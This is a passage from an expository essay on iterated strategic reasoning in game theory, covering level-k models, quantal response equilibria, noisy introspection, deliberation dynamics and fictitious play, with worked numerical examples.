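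Suppose level 0 plays heads 60% of the time in matching pennies and λ, the probability players assign to facing someone one level below them, is 1/3. Level-1 players are willing to mix only if they expect heads exactly half the time, so their equals must play heads 45% of the time (1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 45 = 50). By the same calculation, level 2 plays heads 52.5% of the time and level 3 plays it 48.75%. Each level multiplies the distance from 50% by −λ/(1 − λ), which is −0.5 here. The levels converge to the Nash equilibrium only if λ is below one half, meaning that players consider equals more likely than inferiors. If λ is exactly one half, the levels alternate between 60% and 40%. If λ is above one half, the swings grow until players stop mixing.

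The extra fixed points also mean that the NLK model doesn't always determine which solution will occur, a problem that level models were meant to avoid. In the Hawk and Dove game, two players who both choose Hawk get nothing, two Doves get 30 each, and a Hawk who meets a Dove gets 70 and leaves the Dove 20. With a random level 0, level-k players choose Hawk at odd levels and Dove at even ones. In the NLK model, both level-1 players choose Hawk if λ is above 2/3. If λ is below 2/3, there are three solutions: either player can choose Hawk while the other chooses Dove, or both can mix.

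In the guessing game, if all NLK players made the same positive guess, they would share the prize whenever they met, so each would gain by guessing slightly less. The only solutions are therefore mixed if guesses can be any number and λ is strictly between 0 and 1. Levin and Zhang call computing these solutions a "nightmare" and did not attempt it.

Camerer and colleagues considered letting players recognise their equals but decided against it, partly because this requires fixed-point reasoning and partly because it fitted five sets of experimental data worse. They also cite psychological evidence that people overrate their relative skill. Crawford and colleagues go further, arguing that people depart from equilibrium mainly because fixed-point reasoning is too hard, so a model that requires it at every level gives up the main advantage of levels. That is a good argument about what people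 can compute, but a weaker one about what they believe, because a player can suspect that an opponent is equally clever without being able to work out what follows.

### How much depends on level 0?

The influence of level 0 depends on the game and the model. In the guessing game, level-k guesses tend to 0 whatever the level-0 average is. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, guesses tend to about 45% of that average, so raising it from 50 to 80 would raise the highest levels' guess from 22.3 to 35.7. More steps of reasoning don't remove this effect, because level-0 players remain 22% of the population.

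In matching pennies, changing level 0 to favour tails instead of heads reverses every entry in the table. If level 0 plays each side half the time, level-1 players are indifferent. If indifferent players randomise equally, as is usually assumed, every level plays the equilibrium strategy. But if level 0 plays heads 51% of the time, the full level-k cycle returns.

Crawford and colleagues defend the usual random level 0 as a model of a naive first impression. They make exceptions for games where labels make some options stand out and games where players can send messages. These exceptions are sensible, but each one gives the researcher more freedom to choose a starting belief that fits the data.

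In some games, reasoning limits that freedom. Cohen and Li (2026) show in *Cursed Rationalizability* that level-k play survives k rounds of removing unjustifiable actions whatever level 0 does, even when players have private information. In their example, conditions are good with probability 3/4. Only player 1 observes them, and enters exactly when they are good. Player 2 gains 1 by entering if player 1 also enters. If player 2 enters alone, she loses 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones.

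A level-1 player 2 may imagine that player 1 takes part at random, regardless of conditions. If the imagined probability is more than 2/3, entering looks profitable. A level-2 player 2 realises that player 1 will be absent only in bad conditions. Entering is then worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −0.5, so this player stays out, whatever level 0 is assumed to do. Cohen and Li conclude that the bias in level-k models is in the starting point, not in the steps.

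There is no such protection in matching pennies, because no action is ever removed. There is also less protection in the cognitive hierarchy model. If a player may best respond to any mixture of lower levels, including level 0, then every action that is a best response to some belief can occur at every level above 0. Liu and Ziegler proved this in the paper that the first section drew on, and they see it as close to an impossibility result for experimenters who don't specify how level-0 players behave.

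A later paper, *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (Liu and Ziegler, 2026), studies a model in which players above level 1 must ignore level 0 and respond only to mixtures of the levels from 1 upwards. In some games, this rules out certain rationalizable actions above level 1, whatever level 0 is chosen. The smallest such game has five actions for one player and four for the other. Two of the first player's actions are worthwhile only if the opponent might play c and might also play d, but no single level 0 leads to both c and d among the levels from 1 upwards. In any smaller game, a suitable level 0 can produce every rationalizable action at some level above 1. Many experiments use these smaller games, where the mixture model has predictive power beyond rationalizability only if level 0 is fixed in advance.

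### What does a level measure?

A low level can reflect a limited ability to reason or a belief that opponents stop early. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024) shows that beliefs alone can produce the cognitive hierarchy. In Liu's account, there is no limit on how far players can reason, and a level is only a label for what a player believes about opponents. All players take it for granted that a level-k player expects only lower levels, in the proportions that the hierarchy specifies, and that level 0 chooses at random.

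A level-1 player's belief is then fixed from the start, so this player settles on a choice after one step. A level-2 player needs to know what level 1 does, so the choice takes two steps. In general, a level-k player needs at most k steps, after which further thought would not change the choice. Apart from ties, the predictions are the same as those of Camerer and colleagues.

Ability still matters if it falls short of what the beliefs require. Liu and Ziegler show that a player with level-4 beliefs who can manage only two steps won't reliably make the level-4 choice. The level-k version predicts only that the player's action will survive two rounds of removal.

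A player's choice also may not reveal how many steps of reasoning they took. In the 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012, two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets 20 dollars extra. With a random level 0, level 1 requests 19, level 2 requests 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Level 10 can't undercut 11, so it requests 20 and the cycle starts again. A request for 19 could therefore come from level 1 or level 11. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, requests don't cycle, but levels 2, 3 and 4 all request 18 and every higher level requests 17.

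Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020), in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*, separate a player's level from the number of steps in "I am rational, I believe that you are rational, I believe that you believe that I am rational". They show that a level-k choice reveals a maximum of k such steps only if it survives k rounds of removal but not k + 1. Neither the guessing game nor the 11–20 game meets this condition. In the guessing game, the level-2 guess of 22.2 survives three rounds. In the 11–20 game, every request survives every round because each is a best response to some other request.

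Changing the opponent while keeping the player the same separates beliefs from ability more directly. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people stop early mainly because they expect others to, though they concede that the evidence is not conclusive. Some of the data that Levin and Zhang reanalyse support this view. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a growing pot or pass, and a player who reasons backwards from the end takes it at once. In an experiment by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, students who moved first took the pot immediately in 3% of games against other students, but in 30% of games against chess players. The students' reasoning ability presumably did not depend on whom they played, so the difference probably reflects their beliefs about their opponents.

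## Does noise in the responses make the reasoning converge?

A small change in belief can switch a player's best response, as it did when Moriarty's estimate moved by one percentage point. Few people are that sensitive, and players who respond more gradually might avoid the cycle.

The standard model of a gradual response is the *logit response*. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power λ times its expected payoff, where λ (lambda) is the player's *precision*. With two actions, the probability of the first is

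1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

where d is the first action's expected payoff minus the second's. If Moriarty thinks Holmes is equally likely to choose either station, d is 50 − 25 = 25. Moriarty then chooses Dover 50% of the time at a precision of 0, 56% at 0.01 and 92% at 0.1. At infinite precision the logit response is the best response.

A simpler rule would make the probabilities proportional to the payoffs. But as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, that rule can't handle negative payoffs, and its probabilities change if every payoff rises by the same amount. Payoffs of 1 and 2 would give probabilities of 33% and 67%, while payoffs of 11 and 12 would give 48% and 52%. The logit response depends only on the difference between payoffs, and it makes mistakes rarer the more they reduce the player's payoff. The noise can stand for real mistakes or for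 motives that an observer can't see, such as a dislike of Dover.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the corresponding equilibrium, called a *quantal response equilibrium*, in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* and proved that one always exists. Each player responds noisily to the others' actual probabilities, so the equilibrium is a fixed point of noisy responses, just as a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of best responses. With logit responses, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise disappears.

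The table shows the probability of going to Dover in the railway game's quantal response equilibrium, which is unique at each precision.

| Precision | Moriarty | Holmes | Do repeated logit responses reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | yes |
| 0.01 | 57% | 52% | yes |
| 0.1 | 61% | 42% | no |
| infinite | 60% | 40% | no |

These precisions look small only because the payoffs are large. If every payoff were ten times smaller, a precision of 0.1 would have the same effect as 0.01 does here.

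### Matching pennies with noise

Matching pennies shows why the answer in the last column changes. Suppose each player wins or loses 1 in each round. Let x be the matcher's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and y the same difference for the mismatcher. Both run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and 0 means heads and tails are equally likely.

If the matcher expects y, heads is worth y and tails is worth −y, a difference of 2y. The logit formula then simplifies to a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. With simultaneous revision, a reasoning step is

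- x′ = tanh(λy)
- y′ = −tanh(λx)

The table starts with both players at 0.2, which means a 60% chance of heads.

| Step | x at λ = 0.5 | y at λ = 0.5 | x at λ = 2 | y at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

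Close to zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so each step turns the pair a quarter of the way around the even mixture and multiplies its distance by about λ. The expectations therefore spiral inwards at λ = 0.5 and outwards at λ = 2. The outward spiral stops growing where the curve has flattened enough that x = tanh(2x), at about x = 0.96. The players then keep cycling through the four combinations of heads and tails in the same order as with best responses, but make each choice with a probability of 98% instead of 100%.

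The threshold is λ = 1, where the expectations still converge, but very slowly. A player who starts at 60% heads is still at 55% after a hundred steps. At λ = 1.1, the players swing between 25% and 75% heads.

The even mixture is the only quantal response equilibrium at every precision. At a fixed point, the first equation requires x and y to have the same sign and the second requires them to have opposite signs, so both must be zero. Above the threshold, however, the reasoning moves away from this equilibrium.

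In the matching game, where both players want the coins to match, the second equation has no minus sign. The threshold is again λ = 1. Below it, the even mixture is the only fixed point, and the players reach it from any starting belief. Above it, there are three fixed points. At λ = 2, both players choose heads 98% of the time at one, 50% at another and 2% at the third. Players who start on the same side of the even mixture reach the fixed point on that side. If they start on opposite sides and revise simultaneously, they keep swapping sides, as they did without noise.

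### A general threshold

The threshold of 1 follows from a condition that *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves for any number of players and actions. A logit step turns expectations into payoffs, multiplies the payoffs by λ to get scores, and turns the scores into probabilities with *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each score and scales the results to sum to 1.

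The output of softmax changes at most half as fast as its input. With two actions, suppose the score for heads rises by a small amount s and the score for tails falls by s. The probability of heads, p, then rises by 2s × p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, p rises by at most s/2.

With more than two actions, Wang measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. For a change in scores of size 1, the largest possible reaction equals the largest possible variance of the individual score changes, weighted by the actions' probabilities. That maximum is 1/2, reached when two actions each have probability 1/2 and their scores move equally far in opposite directions, so having more than two actions doesn't raise it.

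The other quantity needed is the interaction strength, the largest factor by which a change in expectations can be magnified into a change in payoffs. It leaves out any amount added equally to all of a player's payoffs, because softmax doesn't react to that. One reasoning step then multiplies the distance between two sets of expectations by at most

λ × interaction strength / 2

If λ times the interaction strength is below 2, the step is a contraction, so there is exactly one quantal response equilibrium and the reasoning converges to it from every starting belief.

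In matching pennies, if a player's expected probability of heads rises by 0.1 and that of tails falls by 0.1, the payoff of one action rises by 0.2 and that of the other falls by 0.2. The interaction strength is therefore 2, and the condition is λ < 1, the threshold found above. The older estimate that Wang improves on allowed for softmax changing as fast as its input, so it would have guaranteed convergence only for λ < 0.5.

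The railway game has an interaction strength of 125, so the condition guarantees convergence up to a precision of 0.016. The reasoning stops converging at about 0.0163, where Moriarty goes to Dover 60% of the time and Holmes 50%. Noise strong enough to stop the cycle therefore keeps Holmes well above his Nash equilibrium rate of 40%.

The condition guarantees convergence, but the reasoning can also converge without it. The prisoner's dilemma has the same interaction strength as matching pennies if each year in prison counts as a payoff of −1. But confessing is always better by at least a year, so a suspect with a precision of 2 confesses at least 88% of the time whatever the other does. In that range, each extra percentage point of expected confession raises the suspect's own probability of confessing by at most 0.84 points. This maximum stays below 0.9 at every precision, so the reasoning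 in this game always converges.

If the players of matching pennies differ in precision, convergence depends only on the product of their precisions, as it did with the weights of the two agents who adjusted their priors. The condition instead requires both precisions to be below 1.

Wang's main example is a single population choosing between two actions, each of which has a higher payoff when more people choose it. The population responds to its own behaviour, and the interaction strength is 1, so the threshold precision is λ = 2. At λ = 3, the even split is unstable and the population can settle with 93% of people on either action.

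The effect is reversed when there are two roads that each become slower as more drivers use them. Another of Wang's theorems implies that the even split is then the only equilibrium at every precision λ. But if all the drivers respond at once to the last split, they fail to reach it when λ is above 2. At λ = 3, they end up alternating between 93% on one road and 93% on the other. So an equilibrium can be unique without mutual reasoning converging to it.

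### Stable and unstable equilibria

In *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, Zhuang, Di and Wu (2014) use this difference to classify quantal response equilibria as *stable* or *unstable*. An equilibrium is stable if repeated logit responses return to it after a small disturbance. The players take turns revising their strategies.

For two players with two actions each, the equilibrium is stable if the product of the players' feedback slopes is between −1 and 1. A player's slope at the equilibrium is λ × D × p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the player chooses their first action, and D is how much the payoff difference between the player's two actions changes as the opponent goes from never to always choosing their own first action.

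Raising the precision increases λ, but it can also reduce p(1 − p). If the equilibrium approaches a point where each player strictly prefers a single action, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the growth in λ. In the matching game at λ = 2, each player's slope is only 0.17 at the equilibrium with 98% heads. If the equilibrium approaches a mixed one, p(1 − p) stays well above zero while λ keeps growing, so the equilibrium must eventually become unstable. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that noise can make a mixed equilibrium reachable only if there is enough of it.

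One of their examples is a tennis game whose only Nash equilibrium has the players choosing their first actions 70% and 60% of the time. With payoffs scaled so that each player's largest is 1, the quantal response equilibrium is stable up to a precision of about 3.7, and no stable equilibrium exists above that. At 3.7, the players choose their first actions about 65% and 45% of the time.

They also study a version of Hawk and Dove in which two Hawks get 0 each, two Doves get 6 each, and a Hawk who meets a Dove gets 7 while the Dove gets 2. Up to a precision of about 10, both players settle on the same mixture. Above that, one player settles on almost always playing Hawk and the other on almost always playing Dove.

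Taking turns doesn't help the reasoning converge to the mixed equilibrium in these games. In matching pennies the threshold is still 1, just as taking turns left the threshold unchanged when one agent wanted to match and the other to differ.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that an unstable equilibrium is a poor prediction because the players would never arrive at it. This argument depends on the assumed steps, since an equilibrium that is unstable under repeated logit responses can be stable under another way of adjusting that has the same equilibria. Zhuang and colleagues present their steps only as a way of finding which equilibria to take seriously, not as a realistic account of thinking.

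### Can players learn their way out of the noise?

Researchers often fit λ to their data, but a theory that links it to experience can predict it. A player who has tried the actions many times should estimate their payoffs more accurately, so precision should rise with practice. Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, points out that this holds only while the opponents' behaviour stays steady. Higher precision can make everyone's behaviour unstable, which makes the old estimates unreliable.

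Compte's procedure starts with random choice, at a precision of 0. It raises the precision slightly, lets the logit responses settle, and repeats. The procedure stops at the *limit precision*, beyond which the responses no longer settle on a stable equilibrium. Compte assumes that behaviour adapts quickly and precision rises slowly.

In matching pennies, the limit precision is 1. The equilibrium is the even mixture at every precision, so an observer would see exactly the frequencies that Nash equilibrium predicts, even though the players are still far from choosing best responses. In the railway game, precision would stop rising at about 0.016, with Moriarty going to Dover 60% of the time and Holmes 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, precision rises without limit, so the suspects eventually learn to confess almost every time.

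Players in different games should therefore have different precisions, which conflicts with the common practice of fitting one value to many games. Multiplying all payoffs by ten would divide the limit precision by ten but leave the predicted choices unchanged.

Compte finds that adding another source of error mostly doesn't move behaviour further from Nash equilibrium. If players of matching pennies accidentally show the wrong side of the coin one time in ten, each player's choice has less effect on the other's payoffs. The limit precision then rises from 1 to about 1.56, while the predicted frequencies stay the same. In Compte's examples too, a moderate rate of accidents raises the limit precision and leaves the distribution of choices almost unchanged.

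Compte also applies the procedure to auctions in which bidders choose among simple linear rules. Learning is harder in all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, than in auctions where only the winner pays. Giving bidders more rules to choose from doesn't necessarily help, even if the larger set includes the equilibrium rule. Compte acknowledges that the limit depends on how players adapt, and that more gradual adaptation would raise it.

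### Noise that grows with each layer

Players who meet only once can't learn from each other's past choices. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004) describes their reasoning with noise that increases with each layer of "he thinks that I think". A player's own choice is a fairly precise response to what she expects her opponent to do. Her idea of how the opponent chooses is noisier, and her idea of what the opponent thinks she will do is noisier still.

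Goeree, Louis and Zhang define noisy introspection exactly in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game* (2016). The calculation starts with any belief, applies the noisiest response first, and works back through less noisy ones to the player's own choice. The prediction is the limit as the number of layers grows. The noise must never fall from one layer to the next deeper one, and it must increase without bound, so precision falls to zero.

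The table shows the matcher's probability of choosing heads in matching pennies when the reasoning starts from certainty that the player at the deepest layer chooses heads. Precision is 2 at every layer in the middle column. In the right-hand column, it is 2 for the matcher's own choice and halves with each further layer.

| Layers | Constant precision | Halving precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
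| 2 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 2% | 15% |
| 4 | 98% | 62% |
| 5 | 98% | 52% |
| 6 | 2% | 50% |

The choice depends on the number of layers, no matter how many there are, when precision is the same at every layer. If precision halves with each layer, the starting belief has almost no effect by the sixth layer, even though the player's own precision is twice the threshold.

This follows from Wang's bound, by which each layer multiplies a difference in beliefs by at most λ × interaction strength / 2, where λ is that layer's precision. The first few factors may be above 1, but when precision falls to zero, the later ones approach zero, and so does the product of all the factors. Two different starting beliefs must then lead to the same choice. This holds in every game with finitely many actions, including games with several Nash equilibria.

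If the noise is the same at every layer, the sequence might not converge. If it does, the limit is a quantal response equilibrium, because adding one more layer leaves it unchanged. If the noise grows with each layer, the limit need not be such an equilibrium, and players' expectations can be wrong. For example, if Holmes and Moriarty each have a precision of 0.04 for their own choices, and it halves with every layer, Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover 53% of the time, and so goes there 78% of the time himself. But Holmes expects Moriarty to go there 67% of the time, and so goes there only 34% of the time. Goeree and Holt regard such surprises as realistic for games that people play only once.

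Goeree and colleagues also describe a version with levels, in which precision is constant for the first k layers and zero after that. Level 1 responds noisily to random choice, level 2 responds noisily to level 1, and so on. Without noise, this is the ordinary level-k model with a random level 0. Researchers who fit level-k models usually add the noise afterwards, so the players in those models make errors but expect none from others. In this version, players allow for each other's errors. The 2016 paper tests whether this predicts choices better in variants of the 11–20 game.

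### What justifies growing noise?

Goeree and colleagues compare mutual reasoning with chess, where the board gets harder to picture the further ahead a player looks. The comparison is plausible, but a chess position changes with every move. In a simple game, each step of reasoning repeats the same calculation, so someone working on paper could do the tenth step as accurately as the first.

*Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* (2004) provides some experimental support for the idea that noise rises with the level of reasoning. It reports an experiment on cascades, in which people can learn from the decisions of those who went before them. The statistical model allowed a separate error rate at each level of reasoning and didn't require the rates to rise. The estimates showed only short chains of reasoning, with significantly noisier inferences at higher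 levels. Experimenters can't observe the deeper inferences directly, so the estimates depend on the model being roughly right.

Zhuang and colleagues reject the idea that later steps are harder, since they consider the steps fictitious. They add that repetition alone is enough to find the equilibria they seek. This is true where constant noise makes the reasoning converge, but in their own tennis game it doesn't converge at high precision. Noise that grows with each step would still give a unique prediction there. The objection that the steps are fictitious also has little force against a model meant to describe how people think.

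Growing noise could instead represent doubt about other people. A player who calculates perfectly may still be less sure of what her opponent believes about her than of what her opponent will do. This justification would therefore also apply to the player with pencil and paper.

Neither justification determines how fast the noise should grow, and the prediction can depend heavily on that. If precision in the railway game falls to a tenth of its previous value at each layer instead of half, Holmes goes to Dover 68% of the time instead of 34%, because he now thinks Moriarty chooses almost at random, and Dover is the better station against a random choice. The researcher no longer chooses a starting belief but is still free to choose how the noise grows. The model also has an implicit starting belief, since infinite noise at the deepest layer amounts to assuming random choice there.

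A researcher can limit this freedom by estimating the growth of noise from many games at once, as Goeree and Holt did with 37 games that people played only once. For games that people play repeatedly, *Stochastic game theory* (Holt, 2026) recommends learning models for the early rounds and equilibrium models for the later ones, once behaviour has settled. A player who has seen fifty opponents choose can use how often they made each choice, and has little need to work out what they think she will do.

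## Does moving gradually or averaging earlier steps stop the oscillation?

Noise makes players respond less sharply. They can instead respond sharply but move only part of the way. With *partial adjustment*, each step covers a share s of the distance between the current expectation and the response to it. If the feedback slope is b, a step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by

1 − s(1 − b)

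At s = 1 this equals b, the full step used in the earlier sections. The table uses b = −3, a fixed point of 40 and a starting belief of 48.

| Share s | Factor | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 16 | 112 | −176 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 28.8 | 55.7 | 18.0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 35.2 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 44.8 | 42.9 | 41.7 |

With a share of 0.25, expectations reach the fixed point in one step, and with any share below 0.5 they reach it eventually. In general, the share must be below 2/(1 − b), so for any b below 1, however negative, a small enough share makes them converge. If b is above 1, expectations reinforce themselves, and moving gradually can't make them converge because the factor is above 1 for every share. With b = 1.5 and s = 0.1, for example, the factor is 1.05, so expectations still move away from the fixed point, only more slowly.

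Moving gradually can make differences between players shrink more slowly. Cournot's four firms had a slope of −1.5, so if each moves 0.4 of the way to its best response, they go from 20 units each to the equilibrium of 24 in a single step. But any differences between the firms' outputs then shrink by only a fifth per step, whereas full steps would halve them.

Partial adjustment can also stop outward spirals. In matching pennies with logit responses and a precision of 2, full steps led away from the even mixture into a permanent cycle. If both players start near the even mixture and move less than 40% of the way to their logit responses at each step, they spiral in towards it. With exact best responses, no fixed share is small enough to make them settle. The response is always all heads or all tails, so at s = 0.1 a player who expects 50% heads moves to 45% or 55%, and the expectations keep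 circling. To settle, the players would have to take smaller and smaller steps.

### Reflective equilibrium

If the share is made very small and the steps very many, the expectation moves continuously, at a speed equal to the response minus the expectation. García-Schmidt and Woodford (2015), in *Are Low Interest Rates Deflationary?*, use this process to model people who hear a central bank announce its plans. A person starts with a conjecture about what everyone expects on average. She works out what would happen in the economy if they did expect that, and moves her conjecture toward that outcome. A number n measures how far she carries this reflection. A *reflective equilibrium* is the outcome when people stop at some n and act on the beliefs they have reached, even if those beliefs are still wrong.

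With a single slope b, reflection to degree n multiplies the starting distance from equilibrium by e^(−n(1 − b)). This factor is always positive, so expectations cannot overshoot. At b = −3 and n = 1, less than 2% of the distance remains.

García-Schmidt and Woodford offer two interpretations. In one, people reconsider at random moments, and each then switches fully to the forecast that is correct given what others currently believe. The average forecast moves smoothly because only a few people switch at a time, much as if a large population were taking turns.

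In the other interpretation, the population consists of ordinary level-k players rather than a cognitive hierarchy, and their levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean n. The average expectation is the same, but individuals can be far off. At b = −3 and n = 1, 6% of people are at level 3 and miss the fixed point by 27 times the starting distance, while 1.5% are at level 4 and miss it by 81 times on the other side. These errors cancel because the model is linear and the shares are exactly Poisson. The errors would no longer cancel if prices or quantities couldn't fall below zero, so the first interpretation is more robust.

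Angeletos and Lian regard the overshooting of ordinary level-k reasoning as a bug, which the continuous version fixes. They compare the ordinary version to the older cobweb model of markets, in which prices jump, and the continuous version to *tâtonnement*, in which prices move gradually towards balance. In the earlier example, where c rises by 1 and b is −0.5, discrete steps give 1, then 0.5, then 0.75, so people react too much if they stop at an odd step and too little if they stop at an even one. With continuous reflection, the outcome falls steadily from 1 to 0.67, so people who stop early always react too much.

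García-Schmidt and Woodford focus on when reflection fails to converge. If the central bank responds only to inflation, beliefs converge when it raises its interest rate by more than one point for every extra point of inflation, a condition known as the Taylor principle. Their 2018 online appendix proves that when the principle fails, as when a bank promises a fixed rate forever, one pattern of beliefs reinforces itself. Expected inflation then lowers the real cost of borrowing, so people spend more and inflation rises further.

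García-Schmidt and Woodford conclude that a promise of low interest rates raises inflation for any finite degree of reflection, although the size of the effect depends heavily on n. Some economists, called neo-Fisherians, had argued that low rates cause low inflation, because the two go together in the long-run equilibrium of standard models when the low rate is permanent. The linear equation shows how reflection can lead away from that equilibrium. Suppose b is 1.5 and a lower interest rate raises c from 0 to 1. The fixed point, c/(1 − b), falls from 0 to −2, but people who start by expecting 0 revise upward, and the longer they reflect, the higher their expectations rise.

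### Skyrms's deliberation

Brian Skyrms developed a gradual process for choosing between separate actions in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) explains and criticises it. An undecided player assigns a probability to each action. She calculates the expected payoff of each action and of her current mixture of actions, called the *status quo*. A rule *seeks the good* if it raises an action's probability only when that action beats the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such actions. The players know each other's rules and starting probabilities, so each can repeat the other's calculation, update her expectations and deliberate again.

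*Models of Strategic Reasoning* (Pacuit, 2012) explains that the player doesn't choose the best action immediately because further deliberation may change which action is best.

Skyrms studied two rules in detail. The *Nash rule*, based on a construction from one of Nash's existence proofs, uses an action's *covetability*. This is its expected payoff minus that of the status quo, or zero if the difference is negative. The new probability of an action is

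(k × old probability + its covetability) / (k + sum of all covetabilities)

where k is an *index of caution*. Pacuit works through a step for Ann, who chooses up or down, and Bob, who chooses left or right. Up and left gives Ann 2 and Bob 1, down and right gives Ann 1 and Bob 2, and the other combinations give both nothing. Ann starts with a 20% probability of up and Bob with a 40% probability of left.

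1. Up is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to Ann and down is worth 0.6, so her status quo is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64.
2. The covetability of up is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, and that of down is zero.
3. With k = 10, her new probability of up is (10 × 0.2 + 0.16)/10.16, or 21.3%.
4. By the same calculation, Bob's probability of left falls from 40% to 37.9%.

With two actions, this is partial adjustment towards the better action. Ann moves 1.6% of the way and Bob 5.3%, because Bob has more to gain. Ann's probability of up rises only to about 23%. By then Bob's probability of left has fallen below one third, which makes down better for Ann, so her probability of up starts to fall and they settle on down and right.

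The *Darwin rule*, borrowed from evolutionary biology, multiplies the probability of each action by that action's expected payoff, then divides by the expected payoff of the player's current mix of actions. Payoffs must not be negative. An action with probability zero stays at zero, so two players who were certain of the wrong actions would never change their minds. Apart from such cases, the probabilities stop changing exactly at the Nash equilibria.

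Some equilibria do not attract players from every starting point. In Harper's first example, one player can comply with a threatener's demand and get a safe 0.5, or defy it and get 1 if the threatener backs down and 0 if she carries out her threat. The threatener gets 1 if the first player complies. If he defies her, she gets 0.5 by backing down and 0 by carrying out the threat. When both players start with even probabilities, backing down has an expected payoff of 0.75, compared with 0.625 for the threatener's current mix of choices. The Darwin rule therefore raises the probability of backing down to 0.5 × 0.75/0.625 = 0.6. After six steps, the probability of backing down is 98% and the probability of defiance is 90%.

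Compliance and defiance are both equilibria, and the rule leads to compliance if the threat is believable enough at the start. Harper incorrectly states that the rule leads to defiance from any start at which the threat isn't already certain. If the initial probability of backing down is 20%, for example, the probability of defiance falls from 50% to 29%, 18% and 12%, and on towards zero. As compliance becomes certain, the threatener loses nothing from the threat, and her probability of backing down stops rising near 39%.

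Deliberation can also settle on a choice that further reasoning would rule out. In another of Harper's games, player 1 can take a safe 0.6 or go left or right, in which case player 2 must guess which way player 1 went. Going left gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if player 2 guesses left and 0 otherwise. Going right gives her 0.8 if player 2 guesses left and 0.2 if player 2 guesses right. With even starting probabilities, left and right are each worth 0.5, so player 1 moves towards the safe action, and player 2 never gets a reason to favour either guess. Harper objects that player 1 would never go right if she expected player 2 to work out that she had. Player 2 should therefore guess left, which makes going left worth 1 to player 1. Neither of Skyrms's rules includes this inference.

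In matching pennies, the oscillation persists. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and the matcher starts at 60% heads and the mismatcher at 50%, the Darwin rule moves the matcher to 16% heads after four steps and 99.8% after eight. The calculation is almost the same as for the agents who multiplied their priors, except that each player multiplies by her current probability instead of her original one, so nothing pulls her back toward the original. With infinitely small steps, the outward spiral becomes closed loops around the equilibrium.

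The Nash rule does better because it pulls the players inward. With stakes of 1 and k = 10, they end up circling about three percentage points from the even mixture, and doubling k roughly halves that distance. *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008), an online simulator of the Nash rule, advises users to raise k if they don't reach an equilibrium.

These results assume that every player deliberates about the same game with the same opponents. *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* (2010) places players in networks where each interacts with only some of the others. Deliberation can then settle on states that are not Nash equilibria of the underlying game, and deliberation rules that led to the same outcome without the network can lead to different ones.

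### Best responses to an average

Skyrms later proposed a version in which players treat each round of thought as an observation. Each player works out the other's best response, counts it as if the other had chosen it, and uses the updated frequencies as the next expectation. The players are mentally simulating *fictitious play*, a process George Brown introduced in 1951, in which each player best responds at every step to the average of the other's actions in all earlier steps.

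Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) point out in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that averaging earlier steps is also partial adjustment. After t observations, the average moves 1/(t + 1) of the way to the new response, so the steps shrink, which is necessary for best responses to settle.

In the example with b = −3, the starting belief of 48 counts as the first observation. The response is 16, which brings the average to 32. The next two responses are 64 and 32, which bring the average of all four numbers to 40, the fixed point. With b = 1.5, the average still moves away from the fixed point, and the distance grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

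A cognitive hierarchy whose players give every lower level the same weight performs the same calculation, with levels in place of past rounds. Level 1 responds to level 0, level 2 to the average of levels 0 and 1, and level k to the average of levels 0 to k − 1. In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, levels 0 to 3 guess 50, 33.3, 27.8 and 24.7, level 10 guesses 17, and level 100 guesses about 8. Unlike the guesses in the Poisson-weighted hierarchy, these tend to zero, but very slowly.

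### Averages that settle while actions do not

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every two-player zero-sum game, the averages in fictitious play converge to the set of Nash equilibria, wherever play starts and however the players break ties. Holmes and Moriarty's best responses cycled forever through the four combinations of stations, but in fictitious play their averages would converge to the 40/60 and 60/40 lotteries.

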